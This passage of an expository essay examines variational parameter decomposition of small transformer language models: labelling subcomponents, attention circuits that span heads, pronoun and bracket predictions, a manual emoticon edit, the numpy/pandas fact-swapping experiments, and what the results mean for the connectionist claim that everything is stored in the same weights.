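| ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

ASPD and PD Transcoder have similar scores but may have found different components, since many components can affect features with related meanings. Cao and colleagues trained all three methods on the same three matrices, so they could match the components directly without further training.

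## What the components do, how they interact and what editing them changes

Agreement between runs doesn't show what the subcomponents do, because two runs could find identical ones that nobody can describe. Bushnaq and colleagues studied this in their four-layer language model by looking at the texts on which each subcomponent matters, how subcomponents combine to produce a prediction, and what changing one does. Almost all of this work concerns the subcomponents from their main run, and another run might not find the same ones.

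### How a subcomponent gets a label

There are two ways to measure how active a subcomponent is on a token. Its causal importance is an estimate of whether the network needs it there. Its activation is

a = |u| (v · x)

where x is the list of incoming activations, v is the piece's input pattern and |u| is the length of its output pattern. The activation depends only on what happens at that one matrix. A piece can therefore have a large activation and an importance of zero, if later steps suppress what it adds.

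To label the pieces, the researchers collected up to 30 passages for each one. Each passage was up to 41 tokens long and centered on a token where the piece's importance was above 0.1. They also listed the tokens on which the piece tends to matter and the tokens the model tends to predict there. They gave all this to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, and asked for an eight-word label. They labeled the 10,000 pieces that matter most often, about as many as are alive.

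Many of the labels are specific, such as "fires on commas and semicolons". Others are vague, such as "diffuse firing on tokens within words/phrases", and one is "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern". Labels can also be incomplete. Two pieces in the second layer matter mainly on the tokens just after the start of a text, but their labels don't mention this. Each label is based only on where a piece matters and what the model predicts there, so finding out what the piece contributes requires an ablation or an edit.

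### Picking the odd text out

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD's pieces with transcoder features using intruder detection, in which a language model must pick out the one text that does not activate a piece. Guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time. The task is easier when the other texts have something in common, so a high score suggests that the piece responds to a coherent category. The researchers chose intruders with a similar density of active tokens to remove one easy clue.

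VPD's score improved "drastically" when the researchers counted pieces with importances below 0.1 as inactive. It then roughly matched the scores of transcoders trained on each layer's activations and beat those of transcoders trained on the final output. The researchers justified the threshold with the reconstruction tests, where dropping pieces with such low importances barely raised the loss, so ignoring them seems reasonable. But they applied thresholds only to VPD, and leaving out the weakest activations might have helped the transcoders too.

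The intruder detection results are evidence that many of the components have their own content, but not that the components are real parts of the weights. Transcoder features do about as well, and they aren't required to add up to the network's weights.

### Attention pieces that span several heads

Most research on attention treats the head as the basic unit. This is a problem if a network spreads one computation over several heads, and activation-based methods have had trouble with such cases. A piece of a weight matrix can span several heads. In this model, each layer has six heads, and one 768-by-768 matrix produces the queries for all of them, with 128 rows for each head. The output pattern of a rank-one piece of this matrix has 768 entries, so it can contribute to all six heads.

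The researchers focused on the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero). VPD found 15 live pieces in its query matrix, 48 in its key matrix, 226 in its value matrix and 97 in its output matrix, which writes the heads' results back to the residual stream. No query or key piece lies entirely in one head. The researchers acknowledge that this alone is weak evidence of shared computation. VPD's losses don't encourage a piece to stay within one head, so small weights in the other heads could be leftovers that do nothing.

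Stronger evidence comes from the attention scores. A head's score for looking from the current token back to an earlier one is the product of a query and a key. Both are sums of contributions from subcomponents, so the score is a sum over pairs of them:

score = Σ_c Σ_k (v_c · x_now) × (u_c · R u_k) × (v_k · x_earlier)

Here c runs over the query pieces, k runs over the key pieces, and R is a rotation whose angle depends on the distance between the two tokens. If the current token matches a query piece with strength 2, the earlier token matches a key piece with strength 3, and the middle factor is 0.5, this pair of pieces adds 3 to the score. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so the same pair can raise the score for a token one step back and lower it for a token ten steps back.

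Like many language models, this one has a head that mostly attends to the previous token, giving it about 60 percent of its attention on average. Other heads in the layer do this less strongly. The researchers traced this behavior to query piece 316 and key piece 329 (q:316 and k:329). These have the largest weights in their matrices, and the network needs them on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens, respectively. In several heads, the pair's middle factor is large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

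To test this, the researchers removed query pieces one at a time and measured the average attention over many texts. Removing q:316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had paid much attention to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference, but averaging over all texts would hide the effects of most of these pieces, because they matter on only a fraction of tokens. In a more specific test, the researchers deleted only the contribution of the pair q:316 and k:329 from the scores on individual texts, and attention to recent tokens again fell sharply in all the heads that had it. Together, these results are good evidence that one pair of rank-one pieces produces this behavior in several heads at once.

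Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that each head reads from to see whether the heads carry the same information. They found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less, which weakly suggests that each head copies a different part of the previous token's information.

### Pieces that the network almost always needs

The same query piece also works with a different key piece, k:119, which matters on 16 percent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries. Unlike the previous-token pair, they interact most strongly at longer distances, and one head seems able to attend to boundaries far back in the text. Locating the last boundary could help the model close a bracket or continue a list.

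So q:316 has at least two jobs, and removing it should damage both. Each job belongs to a pair of pieces, so a list that gives each query piece one label would not show this.

The network needs q:316 on 97 percent of tokens, so q:316 also doesn't fit the definition of a mechanism as something needed only on some inputs. It can't pass the usual test for separate parts, which checks whether removing a part affects only a few inputs. It is separable in a different sense, because removing it affects one aspect of the computation, where the heads attend.

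The boundaries of a subcomponent that matters on nearly every token are also less certain. VPD's two minimality losses penalize a subcomponent for mattering on more tokens, so they would hardly change if training added a rare job to q:316, which already matters on nearly all of them. The main constraint preventing this is the rank-one limit, which allows a subcomponent only one input pattern and one output pattern. If a matrix had two subcomponents that the network always needs, mixtures of the two could also replace them, as with the identity matrix in the toy models.

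Other pieces of this kind include o:806, in the fourth layer's attention output, which seems to work as a bias, adding a similar amount on most tokens. Removing it ruined the model's prediction in one of the circuit studies, probably because later pieces need it to keep their activations at the usual size. A network can have a few such pieces and still use different mechanisms on different inputs. But the second layer needs only about 19 pieces on a typical token, so even a handful of constant ones would be a sizable share. Counting the constant pieces among the 205 that a typical token needs would show how much of the model's work is common to all inputs.

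### "It" followed by "is"

Query piece q:308 is more selective. It has a large activation on linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "exists". Its automatic label, published with the interactive version of the study, is "fires on existence and state verbs (is, was, there are/is)". But Bushnaq and colleagues noticed by comparing examples that the network usually depends on q:308 only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here". In "he is" or "they are", the piece has a large activation but usually no importance.

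The formula for the score explains the difference, because a query piece changes attention only if some earlier token matches a key piece that interacts with it. Two key pieces interact strongly with q:308. One, k:218, responds to "it". The other, k:485, responds most to "there" and also to "here" and "it". When the model reaches "is" in "it is unusual", q:308 and k:218 together raise the score for "it", mainly in one head and slightly in another.

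This works as a crude detector for "it" plus a linking verb. It does not distinguish the "it" in "it is unusual", which refers to nothing, from the "it" in "it is mine", and it often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key pieces also overlap, since both respond to "it". However, k:485 contributes less to attention on that word and missed the "it" in "make it probable", which k:218 detected. The researchers suspected that a better model could have learned better detectors.

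The evidence for this detector comes from weights and activations. The researchers did not test it by removing its pieces. There is also reason to be careful with all the attention studies, because VPD found only 848 live pieces in the second layer, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other three, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their decomposition of this layer is "somewhat pathological".

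### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Even a simple prompt uses hundreds of subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for a smaller set that could explain this prediction. They left the subcomponents themselves unchanged and searched for new importance values for this prompt alone, keeping as few subcomponents as possible while still predicting "her". As in VPD's training, the other subcomponents received random and adversarial masks. The adversarial masks could change only subcomponents that already had some importance on the prompt before this search, which prevented them from exploiting noise from the thousands that had none.

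This left 150 pieces. When the researchers repeated the search without random or adversarial masks, switching off every piece they did not keep, six pieces were enough. The table gives the probability of "her" for each set.

| Pieces kept | All others removed | Random masks on the others | Adversarial masks on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

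Both sets give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, which is a warning sign because an accurate account of the model should reproduce its uncertainty. The search rewards a high probability for "her", so it drops pieces that support other words. Adversarial masks restore those pieces, and the six-piece set then fails completely. Even the 150-piece set loses some accuracy, although the attack ran for only four steps.

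The six pieces show two main routes through the network. One starts at "princess" and passes through two pieces of the first layer's MLP. A value piece in the fourth layer's attention then picks up the result, and an output piece moves it to the position of "lost", where it raises the probability of "her". When the researchers removed that output piece from the original model, its top prediction changed to "his". The query and key pieces that control this transfer matter on almost every token, so the model seems to move the information as part of a general pattern of copying from the previous token.

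The other route starts at "lost" and passes through two pieces of the third layer's MLP. The first recognizes verbs, using some context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it has an importance of 1 on the first "like" and 0 on the second. The second piece raises the probability of pronouns that could follow a verb.

The first route is more general than a fact about princesses. With only the same six pieces, the model also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". One of the first-layer pieces on this route matters for many female names and words about women, but also in unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones, so it doesn't represent a single fact or subject. The specific link between "princess" and femaleness might be in the matrix that turns tokens into activations, which VPD did not decompose.

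The researchers then ran the same analysis on "The prince lost", a prompt for which the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The new graph had 160 pieces. It shared 95 pieces, at the same positions, with the 150-piece princess graph, including those for the verb, but it lacked the pieces that carried femaleness. The corresponding pieces in the male route were less specific to gender. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six pieces that suffice for "his", the model predicted "his". The model may therefore treat male pronouns as the default and switch only when it detects something female.

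One would expect this kind of reuse if the model had separate parts that it combined differently for different inputs. But Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain the full graph, so most of its 150 pieces have no known role in this prediction. At the average of 205 pieces per token, the three words of the prompt would need about 615, so predicting one pronoun takes roughly a quarter of them. A single behavior is therefore only loosely separable from the rest of the model.

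### What the arrows in the graph mean

The 150 pieces are the nodes of a graph, and the researchers drew arrows between them to show influence. The strength of an arrow from piece A to piece B is

attribution = (gradient of B's activation with respect to A's) × A's activation × A's importance

They calculated the gradient without letting it pass through any other subcomponent, so an arrow from A to B represents only A's direct effect, which may skip several layers.

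The nodes are therefore based on ablations, but the arrows are based on gradients. The researchers had stopped using gradients to choose components because gradients can badly underestimate the effect of removing a piece. Each arrow also reduces a nonlinear relationship to one number that holds for one prompt. Nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained the network's computational graph. Their ablations of individual pieces, such as the one that changed "her" to "his", are better evidence than the arrows.

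### Closing an angle bracket

The other case study concerns the text "< u , v", after which the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. The graph has 158 pieces, and most seem to specialize in closing brackets and other delimiters. Two of them, in the MLPs of the third and fourth layers, contribute most directly to ">". Removing either one from the original model lowered the probability to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model's predictions then shifted to other closing symbols, so it apparently still had the information that something needed closing, but not what.

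The attention pieces from the earlier studies reappear here. In the second layer, q:316 works with k:329 and k:119 to bring information about "<" forward. That information then helps trigger a more specific query in the third layer, which searches for an opening delimiter. Because the two layers work partly in sequence, a person would have to understand both to understand either.

This example also shows how a stripped-down model can make a necessary step look unnecessary. When the researchers removed the second layer's attention output pieces from the graph and switched off everything outside it, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1. It fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks, and to 0.015 when they removed the same pieces from the original model at the position of "v".

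### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

If a subcomponent is a real part of the weights with one function, editing it should change that function without disturbing the rest of the model's behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make a model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The model had to predict "o" after the colon in an emoticon but treat other colons as before, so a fixed rule for the colon token would not work.

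They found six pieces in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and little else. They chose one, number 2359, and left its input pattern v alone. They replaced its output pattern u with one that points along the direction the model uses to predict "o", multiplied by a factor α:

W′ = W − (u + α d) vᵀ

Here d is that direction, scaled to length one. The minus sign is there because an emoticon's match with v is negative. If the match is −2 and α is 3, the edited piece adds 6 units in the direction of "o".

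The researchers compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. They trained LoRAs for the same matrix on either 10 or 947 examples, rewarding the model for predicting "o" at the chosen tokens and penalizing it for changing its predictions on the 20 tokens on either side. They varied the strength of this penalty and the α of the manual edit, and compared how high each method could push the probability of "o" for a given amount of side effects. They measured side effects as the change in the model's predictions on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and separately as the change on all the tokens in the data where piece 2359 does not matter.

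| LoRA's training set | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across all text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | LoRA better | Manual edit better |
| 947 examples | LoRA better | LoRA better |

The edit raised the probability of "o" where the researchers intended. It beat LoRA only when LoRA had very little data, and only on text unlike LoRA's training examples. The researchers stressed that this was the first editing technique they tried. The new output pattern may disturb the layer after the edited one. They also admitted that "the example is cherry picked", because they chose the task after noticing that a few pieces seemed to deal exclusively with emoticons.

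The design also favored the manual edit because the probability of "o" was averaged only over tokens on which piece 2359 matters, so an emoticon that the piece missed would not count as a failure. The piece may miss some, since five others respond to the beginnings of emoticons. But the LoRAs' training examples were also tokens on which piece 2359 matters. Without the decomposition, someone would have had to find and label emoticons in another way, and Bushnaq and colleagues see editing as most promising where labeled data is hard to get.

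The manual edit is a more relevant test of separability than the LoRA, because it succeeds only if the input pattern v picks out emoticons. A LoRA adds whatever change works best, whether or not it corresponds to anything already in the network, so its better results aren't evidence against separability. The manual edit mostly succeeded, but on one component chosen as a likely success. A fairer test would edit randomly chosen components and report how often the effects were limited to what the labels predicted.

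### Interaction at shared neurons

Even components with clear functions might be hard to study one at a time. The components of an MLP's input matrix all feed the same neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function to the sum of their outputs, so the effect of one component can depend on the others. If this happened everywhere, the model would be far from a nearly decomposable system, in which the parts affect one another only weakly.

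Bushnaq and colleagues argued that components shouldn't interact everywhere. Suppose one MLP looks up the city where the Eiffel Tower stands and also does arithmetic on the months of the year. If the two circuits interacted at the neurons, each would corrupt the other's results, so training should keep them apart. They also speculated that VPD favors components that interact little, because when many components interact, it is hard to make them removable in any combination.

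To check, they calculated a number for every pair of pieces c and k in an MLP's input matrix:

I(c, k) = [ Σ_i |u_ic| |u_ik| / Σ_i u_ic² ] × [ Σ_t |z_tc| |z_tk| / Σ_t z_tc² ]

In the first bracket, i runs over the neurons and u_ic is the weight that connects piece c to neuron i. This bracket is large if both pieces have large weights to the same neurons. In the second bracket, t runs over tokens and z_tc is the activation of piece c multiplied by its importance, so this bracket is large if both pieces are strongly active on the same tokens. A piece's interaction with itself is always 1.

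For example, suppose c feeds neurons 1 and 2 with weights of 1, while k feeds neurons 2 and 3 with weights of 10. Each matters on ten tokens, always with the same strength, and both matter on one of the same tokens. Then I(c, k) = 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, but I(k, c) = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The measure is deliberately asymmetric because k overwhelms c at the neuron they share, while c barely affects k.

In the first layer, most of the values were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between pieces that the grouping algorithm had put in the same component. Most of the other large values involved a small set of pieces that interact with almost everything. The researchers expected this of pieces that the model nearly always needs, and thought it feasible to study a small number of them individually. The second layer had especially many interactions, which is one reason they distrust its decomposition.

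A nearly decomposable network would show strong interaction inside groups and weak interaction between them, with a few pieces as exceptions. But the method itself produces part of this pattern. The grouping algorithm merges pieces that matter on the same tokens, and the second bracket of the measure is high for exactly those pieces. Large values would therefore tend to fall inside the groups even if the groups had no other significance.

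The researchers call the measure "crude and imprecise". It does not show whether an interaction changes the model's output, and it ignores signs, so it doesn't distinguish pieces that reinforce each other from pieces that cancel each other. It compares pieces only two at a time, but many weak interactions could add up: 1,000 interactions of 0.005 total five times a piece's interaction with itself. It also covers only the MLPs' input matrices, although the attention studies found that the effect of a query piece depends almost entirely on which key pieces are active.

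The plots also lack a baseline. Many pieces matter on few tokens, and two such pieces will seldom matter on the same token, so even an arbitrary split into rarely used pieces might give mostly small values. A more informative test would remove two pieces separately and then together, and check whether the joint effect on the output equals the sum of the separate effects. The bracket study allows a rough version of this test. Removing the two main MLP pieces one at a time cut the probability of ">" by factors of 3.5 and 2.3. If the pieces acted independently, their effects would add on a logarithmic scale, and removing both would cut the probability by a factor of about 7.8. The actual factor was about 12. The two pieces therefore interact, which is unsurprising since one feeds the other. Nobody has yet made the same measurement for pairs of pieces with unrelated functions.

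## What would count as failure, and what the results say about shared storage

Gradient descent always returns some decomposition, so VPD would produce thousands of rank-one pieces even if a language model had no separable parts. Each piece would have an importance value on every token, and a labeling model would probably label many of them. Bushnaq and colleagues assumed that networks have separable parts rather than testing it, citing earlier findings that networks don't seem to use all their parameters on every input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* gives the premise as a conditional: if gradient descent writes mechanisms into the weights, then the weights are a natural place to look for them. It is harder to say what result would show that the premise is false.

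The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows why a single decomposition can't settle this. Its output on the input (1, 0) depends on both its sum part and its difference part. Suppose we keep these two parts fixed, use random masks and mean squared error as before, and let λ be the weight on the importance loss. The total loss is then lowest when the importance of the difference part is 1 − 6λ, which is 0.94 at λ = 0.01 and 0.4 at λ = 0.1. Once λ reaches 1/6, the importance is zero, and the method identifies only the sum part as necessary for this input. The average squared error is then 0.083, up from 0.0003 at λ = 0.01.

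An optimizer can make inseparable weights look as sparse as its user wants, if the user accepts a larger error. Inseparability would therefore show up as a bad trade-off between the number of pieces and the error, and researchers have to decide in advance how bad a trade-off counts as failure.

### Six possible failures

| Result that would count against separability | Why the line is hard to draw | Tested so far? |
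|---|---|---|
| Each input needs nearly as many pieces as the matrices' rank | A low count is easy to get on any one input | Yes. A small language model needs far fewer |
| The output survives random removals but not the worst ones | Long attacks can exploit harmless noise | Yes. The same model fails long attacks |
| Most of the pieces in use matter on nearly every input | Any network may have a few constant pieces | Partly. Some constant pieces exist, but there is no published count |
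| Repeated runs find different pieces | Several decompositions may be equally good | Yes. Agreement is low for a whole model and higher for a narrow task |
| Untrained or scrambled networks decompose equally well | A random network's output may be trivial to match | No |
| Results get worse as networks grow | Poor tuning would look the same | Partly, with mixed results |

Bushnaq and colleagues advise VPD users to check that the number of pieces needed per token is "significantly smaller" than the rank of the original matrix. Their own model needs about one percent of its available rank. But a low count is informative only if the same pieces serve many inputs and the others can be removed. If every input may have its own piece, one piece per matrix is always enough, because for any matrix W and any single input x, the rank-one piece with output pattern Wx and input pattern x/|x|² gives exactly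 the right output. It would also help to know how well the model predicts text with the same number of pieces from a singular value decomposition, chosen afresh for each token.

Bushnaq and colleagues have proposed a way to make the threshold less arbitrary. At present, the importance function sorts pieces more or less into needed and not needed. They suggest training it to predict how much accuracy someone would have to require before each piece was worth including. One decomposition would then give descriptions at every level of detail, from a few pieces to the whole model. If accuracy rose quickly with the first few pieces and then leveled off, the network would have a natural set of parts for that input. Slow, steady improvement up to full rank would look more like the connectionist picture.

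For worst-case ablations, Bushnaq and colleagues would count only those a researcher might realistically make, and they give less weight to failures that affect only a few texts. This is sensible for an engineer, but the test is too lenient if the researcher chooses the ablations after seeing which ones fail. A fair test would list the ablations beforehand.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tried some realistic removals in their targeted decomposition, which splits only the weights that process chosen inputs. They decomposed the same four-layer model for CSS code, using about 7 percent of the compute of the full decomposition, and found 1,638 pieces, of which about 90 matter on a typical token. A model made only of these pieces predicts CSS roughly as well as the original does but fails on everything else, and on English it tends to repeat "the". Deleting all 1,638 pieces would damage more than the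 model's knowledge of CSS, because many of them also matter for other text, so they looked for pieces that matter often on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One of these matters for indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such pieces one at a time made the model's predictions on CSS worse and left its predictions on other languages unchanged. The test was not blind, since they had selected the pieces partly for mattering rarely elsewhere, but it did use removals that somebody might want.

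### Are transformers sparse enough?

A reader commenting on the post in which Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD raised the third possible failure, worrying that the most important circuits might be active too often for the method. The reader also doubted the method's premise, writing that "things don't seem very sparse in Transformers". But they would not have been surprised if small transformers had satisfying sparse explanations, because the reality they model can probably be explained in sparse terms.

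One of the VPD researchers replied that the method can find parts in constant use, such as the query and key pieces that together make several heads attend to the previous token. It would have trouble if many circuits in one layer were all active on every token. But unless the network always uses two circuits together, the method should in theory be able to separate them even if both are often active, because separating them lowers the training loss. The researcher did not know whether it could do this under realistic conditions.

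A simple count supports the theoretical part of this reply. Suppose circuits A and B each consist of one rank-one piece of the same matrix, and the network needs each circuit on a random half of all tokens. With the correct pieces, the network needs an average of one piece per token. A wrong decomposition might have two pieces that each mix A and B. The network would then need both pieces whenever it needed either circuit, which is on 75 percent of tokens, for an average of 1.5 pieces per token. If the network needs each circuit on 99 percent of tokens, the averages are 1.98 for the correct pieces and 1.9998 for the mixtures. The training loss is still lower for the correct pieces, but noise could easily hide such a small difference, and at 100 percent there is no difference.

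The reader's reason for optimism is less convincing, because a network may not store facts separately even if they are separate in the world. Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained their Network A on distinct sentences about dogs, cats and fish, and argued that the network had no separate part for any of them. Sparsity has to be measured in the network, and the results for the four-layer model are mixed. On a typical token it needs only about two percent of its live pieces, but when reduced to those pieces it predicts text noticeably worse.

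### Agreement, random networks and scale

Disagreement between runs would count against separability only if other explanations had been ruled out. Vigouroux and Sharkey list several, only some of them worrying. The runs may have converged poorly, or there may be blocks of higher rank that can be split in many ways. Another possibility is what they call system drift, in which the query and key pieces of an attention layer both rotate away from the original patterns but still match each other. Adversarial masks should prevent this, since a decomposed query also has to work with the original key, but Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently found less agreement in the output patterns of query and key pieces than elsewhere. A worrying explanation for disagreement between runs is that the pieces give the same outputs as the original network but have nothing to do with its computation.

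Vigouroux and Sharkey tested agreement on a very narrow task. The four-layer model correctly completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations for two Python libraries. Two decompositions for both prompts together, run with different seeds, agreed strongly, especially in their input patterns. The researchers then decomposed the model for each prompt alone. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 69 had a close match in at least one single-prompt decomposition: 18 only in the numpy one, 19 only in the pandas one and 32 in both.

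This is better agreement than VPD achieved for the whole model, but the task is much easier. The full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 pieces on these prompts, so each of the 77 probably combines several of them. When two pieces are always active together at constant strength on the chosen inputs, a targeted decomposition can add them into one. The narrow pieces may be stable because the method has so little to separate on these prompts.

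As a chance baseline, Vigouroux and Sharkey compared the first decomposition with an untrained, randomly initialized version of the second. Pairs of trained decompositions agreed much better, so chance matches among many vectors don't explain the agreement. But the baseline doesn't show that the agreement depends on what the network has learned. That would require decomposing an untrained network, and no such experiment appears to have been published for any of these methods.

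This gap matters because inputs alone can make weights look separable. In the toy model with 100 features and 50 neurons, the input matrix would split into one piece per feature even if its weights were random. Something similar could happen to a lesser degree in a language model, since tokens have distinct activation patterns whether or not the later layers have learned anything useful.

The control network needs predictions about as definite as those of the trained model. A freshly initialized language model would not be a good control, because it usually gives every token about the same probability and would still do so with most of its weights removed. VPD could treat nearly all of those weights as unimportant and still get excellent scores. One option is to shuffle the entries within each trained matrix, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. Another is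 to train a network of the same size to memorize random continuations, so that it stores many items but has no general rules to find. If VPD needed equally few pieces to reconstruct these networks equally well, the low count in the real model would be weak evidence of learned mechanisms. If it needed many more, that would be the best evidence so far that training produces separable parts.

Ramsey and colleagues also pointed out that one could train endlessly many networks that all store "Dogs have fur", each on a slightly different list of propositions. They claimed that these networks would have no features in common that connectionist theory could describe. The five VPD runs are not evidence for or against this claim, because they all decomposed the same language model. To test it, researchers would have to train several models separately, decompose each, and look for pieces with matching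 roles. They couldn't compare the weights directly, because separately trained networks can arrange their activations differently, but they could compare the texts on which the pieces matter and the effects of removing them.

The announcement of VPD described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, but Cao and colleagues found that VPD's pieces scored close to chance on single matrices in larger models. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that decomposing frontier models would take several orders of magnitude more compute, and that there would be no known mechanisms to guide the engineering. The largest model in their study has twelve layers and 85 million decomposable weights, about the size of GPT-2 small, and they decomposed it only for the numpy and pandas prompts.

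A more useful test would train several models of increasing size on the same text and measure the share of available rank that each needs per token at the same reconstruction quality. If that share grew steadily with size, the separability of small models would be a poor guide to that of large ones. Bushnaq and colleagues have decomposed two whole language models, but these were trained on different kinds of text, so they can't show how that share changes with size.

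### A failed method or a network without parts

A bad method could also produce any of these six results, as happened with the twelve-layer model. For comparison with their own method, Vigouroux and Sharkey also ran standard parameter decomposition on it, using only the two import prompts. The resulting pieces reproduced the model's predictions, but removing any of them badly hurt its performance on other text. Someone who saw only this result might have concluded that the model stores these completions in the same weights as everything else.

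The fault was in the method. Two short prompts produce activations in only a few directions, so what a piece does in other directions doesn't affect the training loss. Targeted decomposition avoids this by adding a second stream of ordinary text. For each matrix, one unrestricted remainder holds everything not needed for the prompts. On the prompts, an adversary removes varying amounts of the remainder, so the small pieces must reproduce the model's behavior without relying on it. On ordinary text, the remainder stays fully on while random masks cut the small pieces, which penalizes any piece that interferes with unrelated predictions.

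Targeted decomposition of the same network yielded 248 pieces. Some mattered only for numpy, some only for pandas and some for both. A few of the shared pieces also mattered for much other text, such as those active at the start of every line. Removing the pieces specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion but changed predictions on other text by a KL divergence of less than 0.01.

A method's failure on a language model is therefore weak evidence that the parts are missing, unless the same method has succeeded on a similar network with known parts. Toy models provide this check for very small networks. For a language model, researchers could plant a known part, for example by adding a rank-one change that teaches the model one made-up fact, and see whether the decomposition recovers it. Bushnaq and colleagues have suggested applying VPD to the weight changes produced by fine-tuning,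 though their aim was to learn what fine-tuning teaches a model.

A decomposition can also have the opposite fault and leave out a backup mechanism that the network has. Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a check for this, in which they remove a piece from the full model and then remove the same piece from a stripped-down model that contains only the important pieces. If the first removal does almost nothing and the second does substantial damage, something outside the stripped-down model must have been doing the same job.

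To test the check, the researchers trained a small network with two attention layers to copy a number. At each training step, either layer had a 40 percent chance of being switched off, though never both, so the network learned the task twice, once in each layer. The check flagged many attention pieces in this network, as it should have. It gave no cause for concern about the numpy and pandas pieces, but it found preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition had missed some backups. The check works only for the small fraction of pieces that can be removed from the full model with almost no harm. Missed backups matter to anyone who wants to erase a fact from a model, because a backup would preserve the fact.

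A network may also have no true mechanisms for a method to miss. Bushnaq and colleagues note in a footnote that calling components the "ground truth" mechanisms of a non-toy network requires first accepting that such mechanisms exist. If the best explanation is just the shortest and simplest one, as Sharkey suggested to Filan, then a network has no mechanisms when no description of it in terms of parts is much shorter than the full list of its weights. Researchers could measure this, although the answer would depend on how many bits they assign to each unit of rank.

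If a method recovered planted parts from a language model but, after careful tuning, still needed nearly the full rank for everything else, the better explanation would be that the rest of the weights don't contain separable mechanisms. Nobody has run the planting experiment, so there is no such result.

### What each version of the connectionist claim predicts

"Everything is in the same weights" can mean that items share individual weights, that the weights cannot be separated into parts, or that no part of the weights has its own content. These claims lead to different predictions.

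If items share individual weights, as they very likely do in the four-layer model, the components of a decomposition should overlap. Each of the model's matrices contains about 415 live rank-one pieces on average, and a rank-one piece affects every weight at which both of its patterns are nonzero. The items would not share weights if most of those overlapping entries did nothing, which researchers could test by setting the smallest entries of every piece to zero and measuring the damage. If most entries could be removed, the model would resemble the theoretical constructions in which circuits share neurons but the average weight is used by less than one circuit. Either result would be compatible with separable mechanisms.

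One clean removal from a network is enough to disprove the strong claim that the network needs every part of its weights for everything it does. Researchers have now made several. In GPT-2 small, a cut that removed a link between an athlete and a sport left recall of other facts largely intact. In the twelve-layer model, a researcher can delete the completion "np" and leave nearly everything else unchanged.

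Several findings fit a weaker form of the claim, that a network has some removable parts along with a large common core. Reducing the four-layer model to the pieces that matter on each token makes its predictions worse, and long attacks on the unimportant pieces destroy its predictions. The similar numpy and pandas prompts also share many pieces. To contradict the weaker claim, somebody would have to show that the separate parts account for most of what the network can do, and that the attacks succeed only by exploiting noise.

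If the claim about content is right, nobody will be able to describe what the separable parts are for, or editing them will have unpredictable effects. The case studies of the four-layer model contradict this in places. VPD found pieces for previous tokens, "it" followed by a linking verb, closing brackets and emoticons. But these pieces deal with tokens, punctuation and grammar, while the 1990 argument was about propositions.

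### Stored facts

The experiment on import prompts comes closest to decomposing stored facts. The model must have learned from text that programmers abbreviate numpy as "np". Vigouroux and Sharkey erased this information and also rewired it. To rewire it, they picked two pairs of highly specific pieces in the tenth layer of the twelve-layer model, one pair in the attention layer's value matrix and one in the MLP's output matrix. Each pair had one piece for numpy and one for pandas. They swapped the output patterns within each pair, left the input patterns unchanged, and rescaled the output patterns to account for differences in activation strength.

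The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside ordinary code. Its predictions on most other tokens hardly changed, even where the original model had predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. Training had not optimized the pieces to work after a swap, so this is a harder test than removing them. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that they tried the swap only on these two pairs, so this success was not selected from many failed attempts.

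It is less clear how much this shows about propositions. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the task relatively easy because it involves short memorized sequences tied to particular tokens, and they expect that removing knowledge about the world will take more work. On the common-sense view that Ramsey and colleagues described, one belief can be used in many inferences. Someone who believes that "np" stands for numpy can use that belief to read code, answer a question or correct a typing error. The experiments didn't test whether the same pieces matter in all these situations. If each use had its own pieces, the model would have several separable habits but no single part that stored the fact.

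The networks from 1990 would make a good test, since Network A has only 68 weights and its sixteen propositions are known. Apparently no one has published a decomposition of it, but part of the answer follows from how its inputs were coded. Each input is a code for an animal followed by a code for a property. Adding the inputs for "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have paws", entry by entry, gives the same total as adding those for "Dogs have paws" and "Cats have fur", because both totals contain the same four codes. All four propositions were in the training set.

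If a piece of the matrix between the input units and the hidden units produces zero for three of these propositions, it must also produce zero for the fourth. So the first matrix can't contain a piece that acts on "Dogs have fur" and on none of the other three, unless the nonlinear hidden units hide its effects on them. It could contain a piece for dogs and another for fur. This supports the main point of Ramsey and colleagues, since the network probably has no removable part for the proposition, at least in the first layer. It doesn't support the idea that everything in the network is mixed with everything else. The result also comes from the input code, as with the unused units found earlier, so a network with a different code could behave differently.

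### What philosophers replied

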